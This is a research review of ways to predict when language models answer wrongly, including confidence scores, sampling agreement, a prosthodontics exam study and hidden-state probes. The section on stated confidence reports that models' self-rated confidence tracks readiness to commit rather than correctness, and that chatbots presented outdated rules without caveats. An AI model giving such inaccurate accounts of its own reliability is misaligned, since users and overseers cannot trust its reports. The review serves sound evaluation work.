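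Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published the best-known version of the method in *Nature* in 2024. They aimed it at answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. They explicitly excluded systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. They call the arbitrary errors "confabulations", but Kim and colleagues use that word for errors that persist through every rewording.

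Semantic entropy also can't distinguish between answers to the same question, a limit it shares with predictors that use only the question. All ten replies get the same 0.64, including the one that names nitrofurantoin. Scoring each answer by the share of samples that agree with it avoids this, giving 0.8 to the majority drug and 0.1 to each of the others.

Ten samples also take about ten times as much compute as one, and comparing them takes more. If Xie and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a few responses, newer models will give the same answer more often when sampled repeatedly, including when that answer is wrong.

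### How these scores compare across tasks

Agnimo and colleagues ran the largest comparison of such methods, with 46 estimators on four tasks. One task, RAGTruth, tests whether a response is faithful to the documents supplied with the question. The other three come from Bang and colleagues' *HalluLens*: short factual questions, long factual answers, and questions about things that don't exist, which the model should decline to answer. The table gives the AUROC of five simple scores, averaged over three models.

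| Score | Faithfulness to documents | Short factual answers | Long factual answers | Declining false premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| The same, averaged per token | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

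Only the short factual questions test correctness in the ordinary sense, and most methods did best on them, though the 46 estimators' scores still ranged from 0.31 to 0.75. Semantic density and the degree matrix, which both scored 0.75, compare the meanings of ten sampled answers pair by pair, and they beat semantic entropy by some margin. Plain sequence probability scored nearly as well with much less computation.

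In the last row, counting the tokens in a response predicted unfaithful responses as well as the best of the 46 estimators did. Long responses have more places to go wrong. For Llama 2 13B, the share with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. Sequence probability benefits from this because it falls as an answer gets longer, but averaging over tokens removes the benefit. When Agnimo and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, sequence probability still worked for Mistral 7B, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.75, but dropped to chance or below for both Llama models. For the Llama models, it may have mostly measured length rather than uncertainty.

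No estimator was reliable across all tasks and models. Agnimo and colleagues ranked the methods on each task and compared the rankings, using a scale on which 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation. Agreement averaged only 0.09 to 0.13 for the same model on different tasks, and was between 0.30 and 0.71 for different models on the same task. Knowing which method is best on one task is therefore little help in choosing one for another task, except to rule out a few methods that do badly nearly everywhere. One group of these weak methods measures how unusual an answer's hidden states are compared with a reference set. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer need not look unusual on this measure, because it comes from the same model as all the other answers.

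The three models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, all small and by now old. The choice was forced because RAGTruth's human labels apply to responses that particular models had already written. On the short factual questions, these models got between 86% and 93% of their scored answers wrong, which is very different from a hospital looking for occasional mistakes by a strong model. P(True) was no better than guessing for these models, but that may not hold for other models, since a model that knows very little has little to check its answers with. Xie and colleagues got at least 0.75 on trivia by asking newer models a similar question.

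### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get. The user asks the model how likely its answer is to be right, and the model replies with a percentage or a phrase such as "highly likely". This works in any chat window, and for many commercial models it's the only one of the four signals that requires just one extra question and no access to probabilities.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared stated confidence directly with token probabilities. Four models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions given here with four options each, and MMLU-Pro, which has harder science and engineering questions with ten options. In a separate step, each model was shown its answer again and rated its confidence in it, once on a ten-point scale of phrases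 from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and once from 0 to 100.

Kumaran first corrected the token probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the log-probability of every option by a constant, T, and converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. The best values of T, fitted on separate questions, were between 3.4 and 7.8, so the raw probabilities were very overconfident. With a T of 4, the probability of 0.85 for answer B in the warfarin example would fall to 0.41.

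Here is how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, as an AUROC:

| Test | Model | Token probability | Stated in words | Stated from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
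| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Token probability scores highest in every row. Some of the scores for stated confidence are close to chance, typically because the model gives almost every answer the same rating. On MMLU-Pro, more than 98% of Gemma 4's ratings were exactly 100.

Kumaran had calibrated the token probabilities but not the stated confidence, so comparing their calibration errors isn't fair. The errors were 0.02 to 0.07 for token probabilities and 0.09 to 0.50 for stated confidence, an even wider gap.

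A predictor can also combine signals, as Susanto and colleagues do with two of them in their dental exam study. Combining signals offered little benefit in Kumaran's data. When a regression used all three signals to predict correctness, the stated ratings typically accounted for only about 2% of the explained variation on their own, compared with 42% to 87% for token probability.

### Commitment and truth

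If stated confidence isn't a good measure of correctness, it might be measuring something else. Kumaran's proposal is that it reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer, and the experiment has a second stage to test this. After the rating, in a fresh exchange, the model saw the question and its answer again and had to decide whether to give the answer to a user or to abstain. It had not known during the first stage that this decision was coming. Kumaran then measured how well each signal predicted the decision and how well it predicted correctness, and took the difference:

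gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

For stated confidence, the gap was positive for all eight pairs of model and test, ranging from 0.05 to 0.26 with a median of 0.13. For token probability, the median was 0.02. The models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points, so predicting whether a model will abstain is not enough to predict whether its answer is correct. The instructions strongly affected how often the models abstained. GPT-4o withheld 72% of its SimpleQA answers when the prompt urged caution and 35% when it didn't. The gap for stated confidence appeared with both prompts.

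Such a gap could arise if the model has a single rough estimate of correctness, which it reports when asked, and abstains whenever that estimate falls below some threshold. The stated rating would then predict almost perfectly whether the model abstains, but only roughly whether its answer is correct, even though the rating was a genuine estimate of correctness. Kumaran tried to rule this out by subtracting from each rating the part that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

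This is not quite as decisive as Kumaran suggests. If the rough estimate contains random noise, and both the stated confidence and the decision depend on that estimate, the noise remains after the subtraction and still predicts the decision but not whether the answer is correct. The difference between the two explanations doesn't matter for finding wrong answers, because under either one, stated confidence adds no information about correctness beyond token probability in these models.

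The hidden states also predicted abstention better than correctness. Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4's hidden states immediately after it had answered a SimpleQA question, before any mention of abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. The other predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66, about the same as the three output signals combined. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns. When Kumaran added a pattern specific to low stated confidence to the hidden states during the second stage, the model abstained more often. Stated confidence is therefore connected to what the model does next, but only weakly to whether its answer is correct.

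Kumaran suggests that training may reward models for sounding suitably cautious without tying the caution to correctness, but the experiments don't test what causes the pattern.

### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning first, and this changes the comparison. Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models and added two harder tests. SuperGPQA-hard consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) of expert questions that need a free-form answer. Token probabilities were available for two of the models, though not for Qwen on HLE. The AUROC for correctness was:

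| Test | Gemini 3 Flash, token probability | Gemini 3 Flash, stated | Qwen 3 235B, token probability | Qwen 3 235B, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| SuperGPQA-hard | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| HLE | 0.55 | 0.62 | – | – |

Stated confidence now does better in four of the seven comparisons. Qwen 3 appears in both experiments, and the score for its token probability fell from 0.73 to 0.56 on SimpleQA and from 0.71 to 0.54 on MMLU-Pro when it reasoned first. Part of the drop could come from the questions, because reasoning changes which ones the model gets wrong. The drop also has a mechanical cause, as in the warfarin example. Once the reasoning reaches an answer, the matching letter is nearly certain to follow, and any doubt lies somewhere in the earlier text.

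To get a usable token probability, Kumaran had to cut the reasoning off after 95% of its length and ask for the current answer. On SuperGPQA-hard, Gemini often hadn't chosen an option by that point and the AUROC was about 0.52, so Kumaran measured after the end of the reasoning instead. The token probability figures in the table therefore depend on where the measurement is taken, and nobody yet has a principled way to choose that point. The figures may also understate how well a better measure could predict correctness.

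For stated confidence, the gap between decision and truth remained positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and test, with a median of 0.16. On hard questions, these models' stated confidence is more useful than their final token probabilities, but with an AUROC of 0.62 or 0.64 it still ranks more than a third of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers in the wrong order.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LoRU*, show how earlier reasoning distorts the probability of a later answer. They used two-step questions, such as one that asks for a film's director and then the director's birthplace. They supplied a correct or wrong answer to the first step and let Llama 3.1 8B answer the second. Then they measured the probability of that second answer twice, once with the first step before it and once as the reply to a direct question. The probability was higher with the first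 step present in 64% of 1,042 cases. The average increase was 0.30 in log-probability per token, which multiplies the typical token probability by about 1.35.

Whether the first step was right or badly wrong made no reliable difference. A wrongly named director can have a well-known birthplace, so the second step's high probability may be justified even though the final answer is false. Probabilities late in a chain mostly measure whether each step follows from the one before.

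Zhang and colleagues propose comparing each token's uncertainty with that of the twenty tokens before it, and giving more weight to tokens whose uncertainty is unusually high by comparison. They tried this in 65 combinations of model, test and existing method, and it improved the AUROC in 77% of them. The average improvement over all 65 was 5.5%, which would raise an AUROC of 0.60 to about 0.63. The method needs no extra runs of the model, but long reasoning remains about as hard to score as before.

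### Confidence in chatbots as people use them

A chatbot user sees one answer and its wording. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which looks at this situation, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, using five criteria. These included whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits, and whether it gives materially the same answer over time.

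Many answers were accurate, and none of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, all without a caveat telling readers to check.

Asking again wouldn't necessarily have exposed the chatbots' errors. If an error varies from day to day, as in the report's title, the answers disagree, and semantic entropy can detect that. But a chatbot that has learned last year's benefit rate may give that rate every day, in which case its entropy is zero. A good mark for communicating uncertainty doesn't show that a chatbot hedges on the answers it gets wrong, because it can hedge often but on answers that are correct. Checking this would require comparing the hedges with the facts answer by answer, as Kumaran did with the ratings.

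## Predicting right and wrong answers on a dental exam

A predictor can combine agreement between repeated answers with the probability of the answer token, both of which are easy to collect. Susanto and colleagues tried this in December 2025 on an exam in prosthodontics, the branch of dentistry that replaces missing or damaged teeth. Their study is small and has serious weaknesses, but it is useful here because its percentages can be converted into exact counts of what a predictor catches and misses, and because they tried to predict both correctness and hallucination from the same two signals.

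### How the study worked

The 2025 National Prosthodontics Resident Exam has 150 multiple-choice questions. Susanto and colleagues dropped questions that had images or cited a book as their source, which left 98. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. The second, which they call OSS-120B, is a reasoning model that anyone can download.

Each model answered every question five times under each of three prompts. One prompt required only the answer letter, another required the letter followed by an explanation, and the third required the explanation first. The most common of the five answers counted as the model's final answer.

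For each question, the predictor received the agreement (the share of the five runs that gave the most common answer) and the average log-probability of the answer letter.

Susanto and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each pair of model and prompt. With only 98 questions they couldn't spare many for testing, so they used leave-one-out testing. They fitted the predictor to 97 questions, used it to judge the remaining one, and repeated this until every question had taken a turn. Here are the results as counts:

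| Model and prompt | Model's wrong answers | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Flagged | Right among flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, letter only | 25 | 90 | 19 | 8 | 2 | 0.573 |
| GPT-4o, letter first | 23 | 94 | 22 | 4 | 3 | 0.484 |
| GPT-4o, explanation first | 25 | 87 | 17 | 11 | 3 | 0.822 |
| OSS-120B, letter only | 26 | 80 | 15 | 18 | 7 | 0.643 |
| OSS-120B, letter first | 26 | 83 | 16 | 15 | 5 | 0.591 |
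| OSS-120B, explanation first | 27 | 77 | 13 | 21 | 7 | 0.736 |

### Why 83% precision misses nearly half the errors

The highest precision came from OSS-120B when it explained before answering. The model got 71 questions right and 27 wrong. The predictor accepted 77 answers, of which 64 were right and 13 were wrong, for a precision of 83.12%. It flagged the other 21, of which 14 were wrong and 7 were right.

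The predictor accepted 13 wrong answers, which is 48% of all the model's errors. Its precision is still 83% because precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the model is usually right. Accepting all 98 answers would give a precision of 72%.

Precision would be even higher with a stronger model. If a model got 950 of 1,000 questions right, and the predictor accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, it would accept about 856 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Its precision would be 97%, but it would still miss nearly half the errors.

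Susanto and colleagues also report an accuracy gain of 7.14 percentage points, or seven questions. The gain is in the accuracy of the predictor's verdicts, and OSS-120B still answers 71 questions correctly. Compared with calling every answer correct, the predictor gains 14 correct verdicts by flagging wrong answers and loses 7 by flagging right ones. If each flag were equally likely to fall on a right or a wrong answer, a split at least this uneven would occur about 19% of the time, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

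The two signals still seem to carry some information. The predictor caught 14 errors by flagging 21 answers, while flagging 21 at random would catch about six on average.

### What changes when the model explains first

The prompts had little effect on how many questions the models got right, but they strongly affected how well the two signals predicted which answers were right. For both models, the AUROC was highest when the explanation came first. When GPT-4o gave its letter first, the predictor flagged only four answers as wrong, and three of them were right, so it was less accurate than calling every answer correct.

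This is a little surprising, since reasoning before an answer tends to push the probability of the final letter towards certainty. Agreement between runs may make up for the lost information, because an unsure model can produce a different explanation each time, and different explanations can lead to different letters. In a version of the predictor that also used hallucination labels, agreement was the most important signal for GPT-4o when it explained first.

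OSS-120B fits this account less well. Its log-probabilities were close to zero on most questions, meaning it gave its answers a probability near 1. They were useful for predicting correctness only when the explanation came first, and had almost no correlation with it under the other two prompts. Susanto and colleagues suggest that the prompt changes something inside the model, but they leave the question open.

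### Adding real hallucination labels

Susanto and colleagues then gave the predictor extra information in what they call the oracle setting. For each question, they had a reference explanation, a paragraph that GPT-4o had extracted to explain the official answer. Two prosthodontics experts reviewed these paragraphs, and the researchers corrected the bad ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the tested model's explanations with the reference and looked for three faults:

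- An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the reference explanation.
- A harmful extrinsic hallucination adds something that the reference doesn't contain and that the argument depends on.
- A logical hallucination is an explanation that doesn't support the model's own answer.

Harmless additions didn't count. In one example from Susanto and colleagues, a model correctly described an arrangement of denture teeth and added that this arrangement made the contact between the teeth more balanced. The reference didn't mention balance, but the rest of the answer didn't depend on that claim.

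One version of the test used majority labels, which record whether each fault appeared in at least three of the five runs. With these labels, the predictor for OSS-120B's explanation-first answers accepted 71 answers, of which 5 were wrong, and flagged 27, of which 5 were right. It flagged 22 of the 27 wrong answers, up from 14, and its precision on accepted answers rose to 93%.

Another version used the share of runs with each fault. For GPT-4o's explanation-first answers, this raised the AUROC from 0.822 to 0.889 but lowered the number of correct verdicts from 78 to 77. Real labels should not make a good predictor worse, so the drop is probably due to having so little data to fit the predictor.

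### The judge could see the answer

The oracle result is less impressive than it looks, because the judge had a paragraph explaining the right answer. One exam question contains two statements about treating zirconia, a ceramic used in crowns, with oxygen plasma. The first is that plasma gives a stronger bond than blasting the surface with particles, and the second is that it makes the zirconia weaker. Both are false. The tested model accepted the first statement, but the reference explanation reports a significantly lower bond strength for plasma. Gemini marked the model's explanation as a harmful hallucination, citing its "incorrect claim about higher bond strength".

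Here the hallucination label is nearly a grade for the answer, so using it to predict correctness amounts to checking the answer first and then predicting the result of the check. Susanto and colleagues acknowledge that a reference explanation is usually unavailable in practice, and they present the oracle rows as an upper limit. But they call the result their key insight because they say it shows that accurate hallucination detection would make correctness predictable. That conclusion is too strong, because a detector without the reference would have to find the faults some other way, and the experiment doesn't show that it could.

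The labels don't fully reveal which answers are correct. If they did, the predictor would have made fewer than ten mistakes. Gemini can also be wrong. Susanto and colleagues chose it partly for its 1.3% hallucination rate on a public leaderboard, but that figure measures how often Gemini adds unsupported content when it summarises documents, so it is weak evidence that Gemini can spot other models' mistakes about dentistry.

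### Hallucination was usually harder to predict

Real labels aren't available for an unchecked answer, so Susanto and colleagues tried to predict them from agreement and log-probability. They conclude that the two signals don't predict hallucination, and most of their results support this. They trained twelve classifiers, one for each combination of three kinds of hallucination, two models and two prompts. Ten had an accuracy within two percentage points of the baseline, and eight never correctly flagged a hallucination. On these answers, hallucination was mostly harder to predict than correctness, the reverse of the usual claim.

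The exception is OSS-120B with the explanation first, the same setting that gave the best precision for correctness. Here hallucination was about as predictable as correctness. The classifier raised accuracy from a baseline of 69% to 77% for harmful extrinsic hallucinations and from 54% to 67% for intrinsic ones, removing somewhat more than a quarter of the baseline's mistakes in each case. The correctness predictor also removed about a quarter, reducing mistakes from 27 to 20.

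Susanto and colleagues suggest that the other classifiers failed because some faults were rare. Logical hallucinations, for instance, affected about 2% of the questions in three of the four settings, so a classifier had very few examples to learn from. Rarity can't be the whole reason, because intrinsic hallucinations were fairly common in every setting.

Another likely reason is that both signals describe the answer letter, while the labels are about the explanation. For OSS-120B with the explanation first, the published figures imply that about 45 of the 98 questions had an intrinsic hallucination, but the model got only 27 wrong, so at least 18 right answers came with an explanation that contradicted the reference.

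Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, found the same separation on the Spanish exam for medical residents. They asked four open models to give a reason for or against every option, and a judge model compared the reasons with physicians' commentaries. In 13% to 38% of their right answers, the models rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason. These shares are probably too high, because the judge sometimes misread double negatives. The models were about as confident in these answers as in right answers with sound reasons, so a confidence score would not have exposed the bad reasoning.

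The result depends on labelling hallucinations in the explanation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, which would make predicting hallucinations the same task as predicting wrong answers.

### How much 98 questions can show

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual formula for error bars makes results from small tests look too certain. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. Calculated from the counts here, that interval runs from 73% to 90% for precision (64 out of 77) and from 31% to 66% for the share of errors missed (13 out of 27). Even this second, wider range doesn't account for picking the best of six settings.

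Susanto and colleagues attribute some of their gains to noise. When they added the predicted hallucination labels to the correctness predictor for GPT-4o's letter-first answers, the predictor's AUROC rose from 0.484 to as much as 0.763. The predicted labels come from the same two signals the predictor already had, so they add no new information. Because the AUROC can change that much without new information, smaller differences between the settings are weak evidence that one is better than another.

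Leave-one-out testing may have made the weak results look worse than they were. GPT-4o got 75 of the 98 questions right when it gave the letter first. When one of those 75 is held out for testing, 74 of the 97 training answers are right, or 76.3%. When a question it got wrong is held out, 75 of the 97 are right, or 77.3%. A predictor that learns nothing useful will tend to output the training average, which gives wrong answers slightly higher scores than right ones.

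Austin, Pe'er and Korem measured this effect on random data in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024). A fair test on such data should give an AUROC of 0.5, but logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests, which combine many decision trees, averaged 0.48. Removing a random training example with the opposite label to the held-out one each time fixes the problem by keeping the average training label constant. The 0.484 for GPT-4o is therefore not evidence that the two signals were worse than guessing, and part of the apparent advantage of explaining first could come from the test.

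### Earlier and larger studies

Earlier work had directly tried to predict whether a model's answer is correct, although Susanto and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* trained a predictor in 2020 to identify the questions that a question-answering model gets wrong. With this predictor, the system could answer 56% of the questions while maintaining 80% accuracy, compared with 48% when it relied on the model's own probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* followed in 2022, and Susanto and colleagues cite it, but as work on hallucination.

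Both of their signals had also been used in medicine before. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023) used agreement among 41 sampled answers to decide which medical exam answers to withhold. Withholding the 45% with the least agreement raised accuracy on the rest to 82.5%. Bentegeac and colleagues published their test of answer-token probabilities in August 2025, four months before the dental study.

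The larger studies also got better results. GPT-4o's token probability had an AUROC of 0.87 on the US licensing questions, compared with 0.573 for the combined predictor on the dental questions when GPT-4o gave only the letter. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used only the option probabilities on 1,552 Spanish exam questions and got an AUROC of about 0.80 for three of their models and 0.76 for the smallest.

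With 98 questions, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.573 is roughly 0.13 either way, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Bias from leave-one-out testing may account for some of it, since the larger studies scored the probabilities directly without training a predictor. The choice of questions may also contribute, because dropping those that cite books could leave a larger share that, like the one about zirconia, depend on a single paper's findings. A model may have learned such findings badly or not at all.

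Results from GPT-4o or from one specialty may not generalise. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 medical questions from 20 specialties. GPT-4o's stated confidence had the largest calibration error, 0.127, compared with 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Averaged over the models, the error was more than three times as large in the worst specialty as in the best.

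Newer models don't necessarily solve the problem in dentistry, however. Dhaimade and Henderson (2026), in *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 a 331-question exam on gum disease and related subjects, then tried to predict from the models' stated confidence which answers were right. The predictors correctly classified almost all the right answers but at most 1.9% of the wrong ones. The 1.9% represents one of the 52 errors GPT-5 made when it received the questions one at a time.

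The cut-off is probably part of the reason. When a model is right more than 80% of the time, a predictor rarely puts the chance of a right answer below one half, so a cut-off of one half flags almost nothing. A higher cut-off would flag more answers, but for Claude it would not separate right answers from wrong ones well, because the AUROC was only 0.589.

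## Predicting success before the model has answered

The predictor in the dental study needed five answers to each question before it could score any of them. A hospital might prefer to know in advance which questions a model will probably get wrong, so it can send them straight to a stronger model or to a pharmacist. *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) points out that withholding doubtful answers doesn't save the computation used to produce them.

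Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, use a simple rule to route questions among several models. For each model i, they estimate the probability pᵢ that it will answer correctly, and they scale its typical cost cᵢ to lie between 0 and 1. The question goes to the model with the highest value of

pᵢ − λcᵢ

where λ sets how much accuracy the user will give up to save money. Suppose λ is 0.2, a cheap model costs 0.1 and an expensive one costs 1. If their estimated chances on the warfarin question are 0.70 and 0.90, the values are 0.68 and 0.70, so the expensive model gets the question. On an easier question with estimates of 0.95 and 0.97, the values are 0.93 and 0.77, and the cheap model gets it.

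They tested the rule on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The router could send a problem to either of two 7-billion-parameter models or to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium or high reasoning effort.

| Choice of model | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
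| Router with perfect predictions | 95.7% | $6.37 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues emphasise that routing can match the best single option at about 70% lower cost. But always using medium effort achieves most of that saving without a predictor, because it is nearly as accurate as high effort and far cheaper. The router saves about 12% compared with always using medium effort. The last row suggests that better predictions would help a lot more.

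### P(IK) and assessors

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Unlike P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct, P(IK) needs only the question. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output at the last token of the question and trained the whole model so that this output would predict success. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", which teaches the model to output about two thirds.

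Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, the same predictor reached only 0.624. Adding three more tasks to the training data, none of them GSM8K, raised this to 0.752. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

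P(IK) requires access to the model's internals, but an assessor doesn't. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, define an assessor as a separate model that learns from past test results. It estimates

R(r | π, μ)

which is the probability of result r when system π faces problem μ. An assessor for the warfarin question could use its wording and the model's record on similar questions.

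Zhou and colleagues built what they believe was the first assessor for language models. The assessor, a random forest, predicted whether a model would correctly reformat dates, names and other spreadsheet entries. Its inputs included the model's size, the number of worked examples in the prompt and simple features of the text, such as whether it contained digits. For the largest version of GPT-3, the assessor's AUROC was 0.917. GPT-3's own answer probabilities scored 0.944, but they are available only after the model has run.

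The 0.917 probably overstates how well the assessor predicts success. The test mixed prompts with zero to ten worked examples, and GPT-3's accuracy on these tasks rose from 56% with one example to almost 90% with ten. An assessor can therefore separate many successes from failures just by counting the examples.

Later assessors use more detailed descriptions of the question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes an assessor that uses ratings of 18 demands a question makes on the model, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess.

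### A probe on the last token of the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the model's hidden states but leave the model itself unchanged. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be:

1. Give the model many questions with known answers. For each one, record the hidden state h at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything.
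2. Let the model answer each question once, always picking the most likely token, and mark the answer right or wrong.
3. Average the hidden states of the questions it got right, and separately average those of the questions it got wrong. Call the averages μ_right and μ_wrong.
4. Subtract to get a direction, w = μ_right − μ_wrong.
5. For a new question, measure how far its hidden state lies along that direction, starting from the midpoint m between the two averages.

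As a formula:

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖, where m = (μ_right + μ_wrong) / 2

The dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and ‖w‖ is the length of w.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose three questions the model got right have hidden states (4, 5), (5, 7) and (6, 6), and three it got wrong have (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2). The direction w is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and the midpoint m is (3.5, 4).

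If the warfarin question has the hidden state (6, 3), subtracting the midpoint gives (2.5, −1), and the score is

(2.5 × 3 + (−1) × 4) / 5 = 0.7

A score of zero is halfway between the averages, which score 2.5 and −2.5. The warfarin question is slightly on the "right" side. The score can rank questions, but it isn't a probability, since it can be negative or greater than 1. The warfarin question's score therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 70% chance of answering correctly. Converting scores to probabilities would require some checked answers.

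A model has a separate hidden state at every layer, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 questions to choose the best layer. Early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the model. Once the hidden states are saved, training the probe takes less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

### Results on trivia, arithmetic and word problems

They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA to find each probe's direction, then tested whether that direction worked on five other sets of questions. The two baselines were an assessor that received a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model, and the confidence the tested model stated before answering. The table gives the range over the six models.

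| Test questions | AUROC of the probe | Difference from the better baseline |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734 to 0.826 | −0.055 to +0.067 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680 to 0.825 | +0.057 to +0.116 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732 to 0.880 | +0.069 to +0.216 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782 to 0.858 | −0.078 to +0.348 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586 to 0.770 | −0.036 to +0.105 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.499 to 0.601 | −0.099 to +0.020 |

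(The paper's text puts the gain on birth years at 10 to 22 points, but its own results support only 6 to 12.)

On new TriviaQA questions, the assessor beat the probe for five of the six models. A second assessor, built from decision trees, beat the probe for all six, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.90. So if future questions resemble the ones with known answers, the question's text may be enough to predict success. The probe's advantage was on unfamiliar subjects, where both assessors did much worse. Even there it had exceptions, such as arithmetic, where Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence predicted its success better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.835.

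The probe did as well with about 2,560 trivia questions as with the full set of 48,540, and 160 were enough for decent results. Its ranking often carried over to new subjects better than its cut-off. For Ministral 8B, the probe ranked the city questions with an AUROC of 0.840, but a cut-off chosen on trivia had an accuracy of 0.50 on them. Anyone using the probe for routing would need some checked answers from the new subject to set the cut-off.

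The direction may mostly measure how familiar the model is with the subject of a question, which would explain the highest and lowest scores. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. One of the highest-scoring questions it got wrong was about A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882, though the model answered 1892. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" scored near the bottom. Familiarity is a useful guide to whether a model knows a fact, but a model can be familiar with Milne and still get his birth year wrong.

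Success on GSM8K's word problems is somewhat predictable, though not from the direction that works for trivia. The near-chance results came from applying that direction to GSM8K with a prompt that asked for the final number and no working, and the models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on GSM8K itself, its accuracy was 0.65 to 0.67, apparently on a scale that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so that guessing would score 0.5. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained linear probes on GSM8K but let models write out their working, and the probes reached an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.78.

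### Predicting whether a program will work

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tried the same idea on programming. Qwen3 4B wrote one program for each of 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, and 178 of the programs passed their tests. A linear classifier used the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict which ones would pass. Its AUROC averaged 0.881 over 50 random splits of the tasks. Prompt length alone gave 0.657.

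To check whether the classifier was just using prompt length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to predict each number in the hidden state from length, then subtracted the prediction. The AUROC fell only to 0.842. A straight line can't remove a curved relationship, but three more flexible models that used only length reached an AUROC of at most 0.657, so length can't explain most of the result.

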